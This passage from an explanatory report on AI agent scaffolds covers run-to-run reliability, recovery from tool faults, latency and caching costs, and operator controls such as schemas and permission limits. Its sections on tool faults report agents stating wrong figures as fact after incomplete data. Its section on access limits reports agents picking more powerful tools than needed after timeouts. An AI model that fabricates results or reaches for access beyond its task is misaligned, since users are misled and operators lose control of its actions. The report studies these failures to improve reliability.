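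Repeated runs differ partly because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most probable token every time, but runs can still differ. Rounding errors depend on how busy the server is, and one changed token early in a run can change what the agent does afterward. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Even at temperature zero, an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points across runs.

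Disagreement between runs can be hard for a user to see. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answered 50 business questions from a company's data, several times each. On 41 of them, the agent changed from run to run which tables it used or how it interpreted the question. A user who asked only once would have seen a coherent answer and no sign that the next one might differ.

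### Reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measured their four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects an earlier preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The tests were the 165 research tasks in GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The models attempted each task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, tools that failed 20% of the time, and tools whose names and data formats had changed.

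| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success, kinds of action, order of actions and cost across repeated runs | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They chose similar actions in a varying order. |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, changed formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | Most models scored near the maximum for failing tools and changed formats, but rewording still hurt many. |
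| Predictability | Stated confidence against actual success, by three methods | Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, it was no better at separating successes from failures. |
| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how badly | The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, and report safety separately because a rare disaster would barely show in an average. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

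Some of this lag comes from how the score is calculated. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so that part of the average had little room to rise. The consistency metric is also strict. An agent that solves a task in four of five attempts scores only 0.36 out of 1 on that task. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, so the study can't show how much a better scaffold would improve reliability.

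The improvement is much larger in repeated runs of a single task. *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the programmer Dan Luu's website, describes agents that wrote software for the compression format Zstd from its published specification. GPT-5.6 Sol passed every hidden test in about 63% of runs at medium reasoning effort and 77% at a higher setting. GPT-6 Astra did so in over 99% of runs at medium effort. At these rates, Sol at medium effort would complete five perfect runs in a row about 10% of the time, and Astra at least 95% of the time.

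The variation between runs returned when Astra had to implement the email protocol IMAP, which had been too hard for Sol. Astra never fully reproduced Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, even after about 14 rounds of work. So a better model can be dependable on a task that an older model solved only sometimes, yet still have low average reliability on a harder set of tasks.

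### What happens after a failed call

When an agent's tool call fails, such as a database query, the right response depends on the cause. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary errors, such as an overloaded service, where the agent should retry, from errors whose message includes the faulty argument, where it should correct the request. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

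A timeout is harder to handle because it doesn't show whether the operation went through. Repeating a query that only reads data is safe, but repeating an order that reached the shop just before the connection dropped may create a second order.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the answer. The table shows five of the faults and the average for all nine.

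| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Results also varied by model, from 18.9% correct for Llama 3.1 8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. The agents might have failed some of these tasks even with working tools.

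Incomplete data led to the most false answers. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Nothing in the reply marked it as incomplete. In 91% of runs with this kind of fault, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times usually admitted failure eventually, so false answers seem to come mostly from accepting bad data right away, not from repeatedly retrying a broken tool.

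In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) also found that agents often miss tool faults that produce no error message. He put one fault into each run of 24 multi-step tasks, and another model judged whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. The six agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly.

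With those two rates as values of d, p at 0.95 and r at 0.9, the formula gives a 20-step run an 84% chance of success when failures come with error messages and a 62% chance when they don't. These estimates are optimistic because an agent can notice a problem without solving it. In Kraishan's runs, agents that treated the result as a problem recovered 55.6% of the time, and the others recovered 55.7% of the time, but this comparison mixes easy and hard faults. With the type of fault held constant, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

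A run counted as recovered if it left the files, orders and other records in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. About 60% of runs matched after a timeout, a renamed argument or a corrupted value, and only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The figure for corrupted values overstates recovery, because an agent that reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the user has changed no records and so counts as recovered.

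*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with stale values and other faults. Silent errors were also the usual failure. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77.

Agents can also get stuck. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. They usually changed the arguments, and repeated a call exactly in under 2% of runs. The scaffold in Khanal and colleagues' study stops an agent that calls a tool with the same arguments three times within six steps, so it would miss most of these repeats. A limit on total steps ends every loop, but it also stops slow runs that are going well, as the time limit did in Arjmandi's experiment.

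It is unclear whether more reasoning helps agents handle faults. The three reasoning models Kraishan tested detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and recovered about as often. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed level.

None of these fault-injection tests used the strongest current models. Rabanser and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that failing tools did little harm. They injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults, which usually produce an error message, so their result is weak evidence about silent errors.

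### What each part of a scaffold can catch

| Part of the scaffold | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | Overloaded services, dropped connections | Denied permission, wrong values |
| Independent test | Wrong results that the test covers | Anything its author didn't think to test |
| Checkpoint | Damage to saved files, once something detects it | Effects elsewhere, such as sent emails |
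| Step limit | Loops | Wrong answers that arrive quickly |
| Human check | Misread requests, dangerous actions | Errors the person has no way to see |

Ordinary code can retry a failed call without involving the model, which helps because some models rarely retry. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool's reply, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time. The scaffold should retry automatically only if a repeat is harmless. If an order times out, it can check whether the order exists before trying again.

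If the model has to decide what to do next, how the scaffold presents the error matters. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the history and added a new message, in the user's turn, that described the failure and stated the right kind of response. On ToolMaze, a test with injected tool faults, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, it made no measurable difference. The agent-building toolkits from Google, OpenAI and LangChain all include retry or error handlers, but when Woo and colleagues searched in October 2026, they found no controlled test of any of them.

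Kaynar and colleagues tested a more elaborate check, a monitor that combines Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ordinary code. After an error, Sonnet reviews each step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent gives its final answer, the code recomputes any sum, average or count from the retrieved data and checks that the answer's main figures appear in the tool results. If these checks fail, the agent gets one chance to revise. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers as well as fewer false ones.

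An earlier version used a language model to judge whether the final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The false alarms in the formula therefore matter in practice, and replacing the model's judgment with code reduced them.

When data was incomplete, the monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with those rows. To catch the error, a check needs information that the agent didn't use, such as a separate count of the rows in the table.

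Checkpoints limit how much work an agent must redo after a detected error. Suppose an agent completes each step of a 20-step task correctly 95% of the time, and can rerun the whole task once if a perfect test at the end finds an error. It then succeeds 59% of the time and repeats about 13 steps on average. If the scaffold instead tests and saves the work after every five steps, and allows one repeat of each block, the agent succeeds 81% of the time and repeats about four steps. The benefit depends on the tests, because a checkpoint preserves any error they miss.

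### When a model checks its own work

Suppose a specification says a service should answer "accepted, still processing" when an order times out, but the agent misreads it as asking for an error message. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably expect the error message, and the faulty code will pass. In the formula, d may be high for slips such as a mistyped variable, but close to zero for a misreading that affects both the work and the check.

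Models also seem less likely to correct a wrong claim when it appears as their own. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved a wrong claim, with its wording unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to places such as a user's message or a tool's reply. The models then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often on mathematics and logic tasks. A scaffold can use this by having another model, or the same model in a fresh conversation, review the work, though the reviewer may make the same mistake if it reads the same ambiguous specification.

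Telling the agent to be careful has limited effect. Kraishan told the agent to check after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection didn't change in either of the two Claude models he tested. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to make up a value, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction didn't help with incomplete data, where the agents treated their answers as true.

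Stronger models write better tests. According to the essay on Luu's website, telling GPT-5.6 Sol to use a particular testing method mostly made its Zstd software worse, since many of its tests checked nothing interesting. GPT-6 Astra's tests found real bugs. On the harder Pandoc task, many of the testing methods seemed to help Astra, but 25 runs of each were too few to show which ones did.

### Agents in production

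Companies that run agents for real users mostly keep the runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps succeed 60% of the time and all five succeed 77% of the time, so a person who reviews the work this often can correct errors before many accumulate.

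Teams also limit the damage an error can do. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 fix the order of the main tasks in advance. Some give an agent only read access, so that it can write a report on a fault but not change the live system, and others test the agent's changes in a sandbox first. Among survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% rely on people to check the output. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams trade capability for control to get reliability.

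The data come from 2025, so the step counts may have grown since, and the sample contains only agents that reached real users. Pan and colleagues also don't report how often the agents recover from errors.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) analysed recorded runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on test tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform that the agent operated almost entirely by sending requests from a command line. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of failed requests, so the agent usually recovered from individual errors. Failed tasks more often ended after almost no requests or ran past 30, which suggests that the agent gave up early or got stuck.

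### The same scaffold with a strong and a cheap model

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, the software engineer Naresh Jain (2026) measured how much checks add to reliability when the model changes. Jain had Codex build the same web service repeatedly from a detailed written brief. In half the runs, the agent also got formal specifications of the service's interfaces, worked examples, and tools that tested its work as it went. Jain accepted a service only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate set that the agent never saw.

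| Model | Extra checks | Accepted runs | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | not given here |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 |

Jain had expected the checks to save work. With Sol, the stronger model, they used 10.5 times as many tokens and took nearly three times as long, and the results did not change. With Luna, a cheaper model, the service usually failed without the checks and always passed with them. Luna with the checks cost a third less than Sol without them.

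Luna's failures were small. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary on the experiment by an AI agent called Foma, every rejected run still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Some versions of the service gave the wrong reply when an order timed out, and one looked up its password under the wrong name. Luna could build the service but didn't reliably get every detail right, and the specifications and tests addressed those details.

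The difference between three and ten successes is very unlikely to be chance, but ten successes don't prove that Luna will always succeed. An agent that passes 74% of the time would still pass ten in a row about once in 20 tries. The experiment also covered only one new service, with an unusually detailed brief. It combined the specifications with the tests, so it can't show which of them helped Luna.

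It leaves out a simpler option, which is to run Luna without the extra checks, apply the 178 tests at the end and start again after a failure. If three runs in ten succeed, this would take about 3.3 attempts on average. This approach would be cheaper than the full set of checks if a plain Luna run cost less than about eight cents.

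## Latency and running cost

Jain's extra checks nearly tripled the time GPT-6 Sol took to build a service it already built correctly without them. Each round trip adds some time and expense. A model spends most of its own time writing new text, but most of the bill for a long run is for rereading earlier text.

### Where the time goes

A round trip takes time in three ways. The model reads and writes, the tool runs, and the agent waits for other things, such as a busy server, a container that is still starting or a person's approval. If every step needs the result of the one before, these times add up:

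elapsed time = sum over all steps of (model time + tool time + waiting)

If some steps run in parallel, total latency is the time taken by the slowest chain of dependent steps. Two searches that take 2 and 5 seconds and start together add 5 seconds, so speeding up the 2-second search would not reduce the total.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, timed Claude Code with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on five benchmarks. Tools took 2% to 29% of the time, and the model took the rest. The tools' share was largest on GAIA, where agents search the web and fetch pages. Writing new tokens took at least 91% of the model's time, because the server reused its earlier work on the history and processed only the new input.

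Other kinds of work divide their time differently. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), something other than the language model took most of the time in five of ten applications. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which included start-up time, found that on software tasks, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the time, the model 40% to 45%, and the tools 13% to 24%. Doubling the model's speed would shorten those runs by less than a quarter.

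A few very slow tool calls can also affect latency more than the typical call. In *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

### Parallel calls, scripts and guesses

Suppose each model call takes 3 seconds and each tool call (a lookup or command) takes 1 second. The table shows how long three tasks take if the model makes one tool call at a time, requests several at once, or writes one script that makes them all.

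| Task | One call at a time | Parallel calls | One script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the warmest of ten cities | 43 s | 7 s | 16 s |
| Find a customer's account, then the latest order, then the parcel | 15 s | 15 s | 9 s |
| Find a bug with five commands, choosing each after reading the last result | 23 s | 23 s | 23 s |

Handling the ten cities one call at a time takes ten lookups and eleven model calls, including the one that writes the answer. With parallel calls, the model runs only twice and the ten lookups take the time of one. A script also needs only two model calls, but a simple loop still makes the lookups one after another.

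Parallel calls can't help with the parcel, because the order number isn't available until the second lookup returns. A script can pass each result to the next lookup, which removes the model calls in between but not the lookups. Neither method helps with the bug, because the model has to read each result before it can decide what to do next.

*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from parallel calls on 100 BrowseComp questions. With one call per step, GPT-5 answered 66% correctly, took 25 minutes per question on average, and cost $102.50 in total. When instructed to make three calls per step, it answered 68% correctly, took 15 minutes per question, and cost $65.70. Part of the saving comes from the model reasoning once per batch instead of once per search. But the same instruction made an open-weight Qwen3 model take 52 steps on average instead of 19, while its score rose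 from 8% to 11%.

Searches for obscure facts are unusually easy to split up. According to *SPORK*, only 15% to 25% of tool calls on GAIA and SWE-bench can run alongside the call before them. If tools take a fifth of a run and a fifth of the calls can overlap, overlapping them saves about 4% of the time, assuming the calls are of similar length. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found a similar limit for agents that operate a screen. The longest chain of steps was about 2.2 times shorter than doing the parts in turn on tasks that divide into separate parts, but there was almost no difference on serial tasks.

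A scaffold can also start a tool call before the model asks for it. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a method in which a small, fast model guesses the next call while the main model is still writing. The scaffold runs the guessed call and stores the result, so if the main model requests the same call, the result is ready or on its way. If the guess is right with probability h, the tool takes t seconds, and the main model has m seconds left to write, the average saving is h × min(t, m) seconds. With h at 0.8 and m at 3, the method saves 0.8 seconds on a one-second lookup and only 2.4 seconds on a one-minute test.

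In recorded runs of Terminal-Bench, *AOSpec* (2026) cut elapsed time by 11.8% to 32.5% by guessing both tool calls and their results. It favours guesses about slow calls, because a few of these account for most of the tool time. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sometimes accepts calls that a small model has already made, so the large model skips those steps. This cut latency by 18.59% on a simulated telecom help desk, with no loss in score.

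Waiting for tools may be the smaller part of the delay. In *ETA*'s (2026) experiments, the model often kept reasoning after the predicted tool call had returned its result. This reasoning took 38.9% of the elapsed time, nine times as much as running tool calls during reasoning could save. *ETA* therefore ends the reasoning early when the predicted call has stopped changing and its result has arrived.

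Making tool calls on a guess, like retrying them automatically, is safe only if an unneeded call does no harm. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that even when a search is discarded, the outside service has already seen the query.

Predicting a tool's result instead of waiting for it helps least with the steps that delay an agent most. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the model continue from its prediction and discard the work if the real result differs. This can work for saving a file, which almost always succeeds. But an agent runs a failing test to learn why it fails, and if the model could reliably predict the error message, it would hardly need to run the test.

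### The cost of rereading

Suppose an agent's first prompt has c tokens and each round adds a more. Round k then reads c + (k − 1)a tokens, and n rounds read

nc + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 50 rounds, a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more each round, that is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens, though the last prompt contains only 108,000. Doubling the rounds to 100 raises the total to 10.9 million, because the second term grows with the square of n.

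Caching makes this reading much cheaper without reducing the number of tokens. The provider saves the internal state the model computed while processing a text, so when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what follows. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a token and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. At $5 per million input tokens, the 50 rounds cost $14.75 without caching and $2.10 with it, for storing 108,000 tokens and reading 2.84 million.

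The cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, an account by developers of a coding agent, cache reads made up half the cost of one session by the time its history reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% of the $12.93 total by the end. The developers add that the number of calls also matters, so giving the model a long file in one call is cheaper than making it ask five times. *Watch out for cache read costs* estimates that taking 10% fewer turns reduces an agent's cost by about 16%.

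Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, report that one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company, cost $8,785. Of that, $7,601 was for rereading cached input and only $504 was for the text the model wrote. The average request had about 480,000 tokens of input, so rereading alone cost about 24 cents per request. Without caching, the total would have been $77,059.

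These savings last only as long as the cache. A provider deletes stored text after a while, so a user who takes a long break may pay to store it again. On a company's own servers, too many agents can fill the memory. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing one server from 15 to 20, the share of input read from the cache fell from 99% to 17%, and each agent's writing speed fell from 30 to 17 tokens per second.

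Compaction reduces both the number of tokens the model reads and the cost. If the scaffold in the example replaces the history after round 25 with a 2,000-token summary, the model reads 1.81 million tokens instead of 2.95 million, including the call that writes the summary. With caching, the cost falls only from $2.10 to about $1.60, because most of the tokens saved would have been billed at the lower cached rate. Compaction saves more over longer runs, since compacting at regular intervals makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent may need extra rounds to find details that the summary left out. On ARC-AGI-3, though, the adapter that combined compaction with retained reasoning made GPT-6 Astra more than three times as fast on games it could solve either way.

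### Token use in different scaffolds

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task. They divided total tokens, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
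|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, pass rates differ by at most 8 points, but OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose.

The 40-fold figure is probably much too high. Goose's reported count with Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns, which leaves little room for instructions and even less for a history. Even a fixed prompt of 2,000 tokens would use 36,000 over 18 turns. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different counter from the one they used for the other scaffolds, and it seems to leave out most of the tokens reread on each turn. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

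Dan and colleagues found a gap of about that size on their repaired coding benchmark. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every scaffold. According to the headline of Dickson's article on the HarnessTax study, the difference in cost was up to threefold. In Arjmandi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $164 more in Deep Agents than in Anthropic's own scaffold, and $124 of that was for cache reads.

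Vats and Golev also counted idle turns, in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command. OpenCode averaged about two per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. They call these turns a "wait tax", because the user waits for a model call and may then have to check what the agent did. Two idle turns in a run of more than 20 make up less than a tenth of the round trips, and some may contain useful reasoning. Failed runs probably waste more. In Dan and colleagues' runs, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

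### Agents that people wait for

Many deployed agents don't need to respond quickly. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of production agents could take minutes or longer to respond, mostly because they did background work that had taken people much longer. Only 5 of the 20 teams they interviewed needed answers in real time. The support-chat agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) had a limit of 90 seconds per reply, including queueing and tool calls. Over about five weeks in service, at least 95% of each day's replies met that limit.

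Phone calls allow much less time. When people talk to each other, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an agent that negotiates freight rates for a logistics company. Two, built with the toolkits Pipecat and LiveKit, convert speech to text, send the text to a language model and read out the reply. The third uses GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks directly. A program played a truck operator's recorded lines in 77 calls per version and measured how long the operator would have waited for an answer.

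| Version | Median wait, all replies | Without a tool call | With a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| LiveKit | 3.1 s | 2.1 s | 3.2 s |
| GPT-Live | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |

A tool call added about a second in every version, which was more than any difference in latency between the versions. The tools did very little work, such as checking an offer against a maximum price, so most of the extra second probably came from the additional model call. The replies that needed a tool may also have been harder to produce.

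The figures developers publish can make agents look faster than this. Pipecat's own measurement was 9% below the wait a listener would experience, and LiveKit's was 22% below. OpenAI's figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live matches the model's own timestamps but leaves out the time the audio takes to travel. *Voice Agents* (2026) warns that "latency" can refer to several such intervals, so two figures are comparable only if they start and stop at the same events.

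Some voice agents fill the delay by talking. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the voice model Ultravox said something like "Let me check on that" before calling a tool in 88% of cases. Callers heard a first word after 3.9 seconds, but the tool call started later than in any other system, and the task took 8.4 seconds to finish, compared with 4.25 seconds for the fastest system. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) explores reasoning and calling tools while the caller is still speaking. This is risky because callers may change their minds. In one recorded line from the freight test, the caller asks for 18,000 pesos and then corrects the amount to 18,500.

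### When a round trip is too slow

Brooker's case for judging the whole agent assumes that it completes the task with its tools. Under a deadline, it must also do so in time. If a phone agent has to reply within a fifth of a second, it can't wait for a tool call that takes a full second. It has to rely on what the model can do unaided, so a weakness in mental arithmetic matters even though a calculator is available.

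With a slightly longer deadline, the tool may be the only way to answer in time. Peng and colleagues give a speed of 66 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.8. At that speed, o1's 2,357-token multiplication would take about 36 seconds, while the 140 tokens GPT-5 needed with Python would take about 2 seconds plus the round trip to the tool. A calculation that needs more than a few lines of working is usually quicker with a tool.

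A tool's delay matters little when nobody is waiting. GPT-5 answered 8% of the BrowseComp questions without tools and 68% when it could search for about 15 minutes on each. For someone who can wait that long, search gives the model an ability it otherwise lacks.

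## What scaffolding lets an operator control

Each round trip slows an agent down, but it lets the scaffold inspect a call before the call runs. Operators use these inspections to control the form of the model's output, the actions the agent can take, and whether the agent does what people meant. Software can guarantee a good deal about form, less about actions, and almost nothing about whether the agent does what people meant.

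Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Its `refund` tool takes an order number, an amount, a card and a reason from a fixed list. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $200 without approval, paid to the card used for the purchase. A customer writes that the $25 lamp in order 1042 arrived broken. The order also included an undamaged $60 kettle, so the agent should refund $25.

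| Control over | What software guarantees | What it makes likely | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The call has an order number, a numeric amount, a card and a listed reason | Other software can use the values | Whether $25 is the right amount |
| Actions | No refund above $200 runs, and none goes to another card | A reviewer stops a bad refund within those limits | Whether the lamp was really broken |
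| What people meant | Nothing | The agent follows the policy and the customer's request | Wishes that nobody wrote down |

### The form of a call

A schema is the part of a tool's declaration that lists its fields and the values they accept. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. Chavan (2026) explains in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* that software uses the schema to work out which tokens could come next and blocks the rest.

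Suppose the refund agent has written `"amount":` and gives a 50% chance to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, 40% to 25 and 10% to 60. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark and rescales the other two chances to 80% and 20%. The call will now certainly contain a number, but there is a 20% chance that it will be the wrong one, 60, which is the price of the kettle.

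OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, lists two exceptions to the guarantee. The model may refuse the request for safety reasons, or it may reach the token limit before finishing its output.

Correctly formatted output can also make an agent more capable. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model, and with it all of them did. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraint raised their scores on that task from zero to full marks.

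Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, which passed because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model wrote both calls but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and still got full marks, because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured form and correctness separately on tasks from BFCL v4, the benchmark that Patel and colleagues used to compare JSON with code. A call was correct if it named the expected function with the expected arguments. The last column covers requests that no available tool was suitable for.

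| Model | Valid form, no schema | Correct call, no schema | Correct call, with schema | Rightly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, so the schema changed nothing, and nearly half their calls were still wrong. For Qwen, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct ones by only 5.5. Patel and colleagues found that larger models do better. Enforcing a format can also make answers worse. In another of Verma's tests, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

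A schema that lists the permitted tools can also make a model less likely to decline when none of them fits. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each question came with ten tools and the option of answering "None". When the software allowed only those eleven answers, the models chose the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language. But in four of the six, they correctly answered "None" less often, with a drop of as much as 29.5 points. A refund agent with this weakness might issue a refund to a customer who only asked how long refunds take.

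Operators can force a model to call a tool, but the call may be pointless. In *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer describes a model that had to use a calculator and was asked for the capital of the USA. It calculated 2 + 3, which fitted the schema. Meijer finds that leaving the choice to the model works best in practice, but then the operator can't be sure that the model will call a tool when it should, or that it will use the result. When a calculator returned 0 for 1 + 2, the model told the user 3. The model was right, but a refund agent that ignored a tool's result in the same way could tell a customer that the money was on its way after the payment had failed.

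A schema also enforces only what its author put into it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that the description of one Google Calendar setting limits a page of results to 250 entries, but the schema gives no maximum. Constrained decoding would therefore allow a request for 1,000. If the shop mentions its $200 limit only in the description of `refund`, the model may exceed it.

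### Which actions can run

To guarantee its $200 refund limit, the shop has to enforce it in the software that runs the model's refund call. That software checks the amount against the limit and the card against the order record, and returns an error if either check fails, so a $300 refund fails whatever the model writes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which an operator can apply least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a job needs. For the refund agent, the shop can hide tools the agent doesn't need, allow `refund` only at the step that requires it, and cap the amount. It can also remove card numbers from the records the model reads, and give no payment access to a second agent that only writes apologies.

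Developers often grant more access than this because a flexible agent is more useful, and agents use the extra access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. If the shop's agent also has an administrator's tool that can edit any payment record, a timeout in `refund` makes the agent more likely to use that tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to treat broader access as a last resort, but only removing the tool guarantees that the agent can't use it.

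*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested software rules on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The agents work under a written policy, use tools that read or change records, and must refuse some requests (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The rules blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs and 131 of 1,368 retail runs. The blocked calls included 42 cancellations that didn't qualify and 24 refunds to the wrong destination. The agent still completed the task in 160 of the 199 runs with a blocked call.

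Some rules depend on facts that software can't look up. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the airline policy into separate requirements. A customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the insurance covers the customer's reason. Software can check the first three against the booking, but the customer's reason comes only from the conversation, and the customer may be lying. Similarly, the shop's software can confirm that order 1042 contained a $25 lamp but not that the lamp arrived broken.

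The guarantee also holds only if the operator sets the boundary correctly. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had connected some of its cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to be simulations, to the real internet.

### How carefully people approve actions

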